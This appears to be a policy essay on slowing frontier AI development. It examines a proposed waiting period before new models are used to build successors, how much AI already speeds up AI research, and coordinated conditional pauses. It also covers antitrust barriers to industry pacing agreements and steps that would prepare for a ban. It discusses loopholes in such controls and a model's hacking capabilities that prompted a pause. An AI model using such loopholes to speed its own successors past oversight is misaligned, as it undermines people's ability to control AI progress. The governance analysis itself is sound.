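Amodei's fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He recommends that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a model with significantly greater capabilities before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which the model may still do safety and security research, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

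Suppose a new model would let researchers work s times as fast as the previous model does. If they have to wait w days before using it, they lose

w × (1 − 1/s)

days, provided that the next model takes them longer than w days to build with the old one.

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay with a 14-day wait | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
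| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

An advantage of a waiting period is that it slows research little while AI is only a modest help to researchers, and more as AI takes over their work. But it delays each model by no more than the length of the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, a 14-day wait adds at most 84 days, and a 90-day wait at most about a year and a half. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

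The company can also keep using its previous model during the wait. Once that model can build a successor in less than 90 days, even the longer waiting period stops being a real limit. To prevent this, the law would have to restrict how much any AI model, old or new, can do without people.

Inspectors could check compliance with a waiting period fairly easily, using the date when training ended and records of what the model had done since. Deciding which models have "significantly greater capabilities" is harder, because a company could train ten slightly better models in a row. Safety research is another loophole, since making a model more reliable also makes it more useful for building the next one.

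### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A stricter law might take effect only when AI was making research much faster, and regulators would need a good way to measure that. The most common measure is the amount of code. Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code by June 2026, and that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

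Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them, and DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen steadily. The company attributed one recent model's unusually good score to more compute and organisational investment.

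The figures are easier to reconcile than they look. If coding makes up a share p of the work needed for a better model, and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/k)

times as fast. With coding at half the work and eight times as fast, the project speeds up about 1.8 times, which is close to what METR found at Anthropic. If coding is only a fifth of the work and the rest consists of waiting for experiments to finish, the project speeds up about 1.2 times, which might be hard to notice. Eight times as much code isn't necessarily eight times as much useful work, either. Progress can also look steady because AI is making up for research that has become harder.

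Both companies have a motive to distort their reports. Anthropic wants support for a speed limit and wants investors to believe in its technology, while DeepMind may prefer to avoid new rules. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, made the company's position less clear in an interview published on 29 November, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The share of code that AI writes would therefore be a poor trigger for a legal limit. A better trigger would be an estimate like METR's of how much slower progress would be without AI, provided that it is made by an outsider with access to the company's records.

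### A power to order a pause

Amodei's last principle would let the government block training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). This would be a pause that ends once those improvements are made. In June he had thought such measures premature, though he allowed that AI might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

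Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, worked out how a conditional pause could cover several companies at once. The scheme that Alaga and Schuett describe in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) has five steps:

1. Testers check every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on the market and stops publishing related research.
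3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an outside auditor's help.
5. Work restarts once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The third step gives a company less reason to hide a bad result. A company that reports one and has to stop alone falls behind its rivals, but if they have to stop too, it loses only time. Under this scheme, when OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, partly because of Astra's hacking skills, Anthropic and Google would also have had to halt work on similar models.

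Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get companies to pause. Companies could respond to public pressure alone, sign a contract with each other, all hire the same auditor, or obey a law. They found the common auditor especially promising because it would apply the same tests to everyone and companies might accept it. They left open what counts as failing a test and which models are "similar" to the one that failed, and rivals would fight over both. They also warn that a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

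All four versions depend on developers taking part, and a company outside the scheme could use the pause to overtake the others. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international body able to slow progress. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI, had suggested a similar body, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and raised the possibility of capping how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. Such a body could cover foreign developers, but like a ban, it would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing.

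### Why can't the companies simply agree to slow down?

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five state legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with one another that outsiders could verify. The legislators did not want it to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

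American competition law makes it risky for developers to agree to delay better models. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly hostile to competitors who agree to produce less, which such a delay closely resembles. Customers who sued successfully could collect three times their losses. Restricting research rather than sales is no defence, since in 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Good intentions are no defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule against competitive bidding among engineers, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. It said, in effect, that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

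The simplest way to avoid the antitrust problem is for Congress to require a slowdown by law. A company that slows down because a statute requires it has not conspired, and rivals may lawfully lobby for such a statute together. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from the Sherman Act. Even without new legislation, the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But Trump would have to want a slowdown, and he has said he doesn't.

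The state legislators may have more power than they used in their statement. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that limited sales of raisins, because the state had imposed it. Later decisions extended this protection from antitrust law to private companies that restrict competition under a clear state policy and active state supervision. California could therefore try to pass a law that authorises and supervises a pacing agreement. An appeal to the companies doesn't count as such a law, and Congress could override a law that California passed.

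Alaga and Schuett suspect that separate contracts with a common third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they stress that they aren't experts. This is doubtful, since courts sometimes treat separate contracts with one organiser as a single conspiracy, as an appeals court did in 2015 with Apple and the big book publishers. European law is more flexible. It permits some agreements whose benefits outweigh the loss of competition, and in 2000 the European Commission let manufacturers agree to stop making their least efficient washing machines.

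This mainly obstructs a company's promise to wait if its competitors also wait, which is what frightened competitors most need from each other. A company can still slow down on its own or share a method for making models safer.

### Which requirements would prepare for a ban?

Licences for large training runs would do the most to prepare for a ban, because a government would have to set up a register of clusters and hire staff who understand training, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need first. Embedded evaluators could confirm that a company had stopped development. A legal limit on automated research would give inspectors practice at monitoring it, which would help because the draft treaty is weakest on research. Incident reports would also be useful, since past prohibitions often followed a frightening event that was widely known.

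Liability rules and requirements to publish safety frameworks would do little to prepare for a ban, because neither gives officials the means to stop a training run. The Accord's auditors would not help much either unless they reported to the government as well as to the company.

Some of these measures could also make a ban harder to pass. Once an agency has approved a company's models as safe, the company will cite the approval against anyone who wants to stop it. A licence holder may also demand compensation for losing its licence. Congress could reduce these problems by issuing short-term licences that explicitly allow the government to suspend them.

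Domestic inspectors are not enough to prepare for an international ban, because neither the American nor the Chinese government has reason to believe an evaluator who reports only to the other. If Congress required companies to have evaluators, it could let them share a few findings abroad, such as whether a company had kept to its waiting period, without revealing how its models work. Each government would then learn how far it could trust the other's inspectors before its own safety depended on them.
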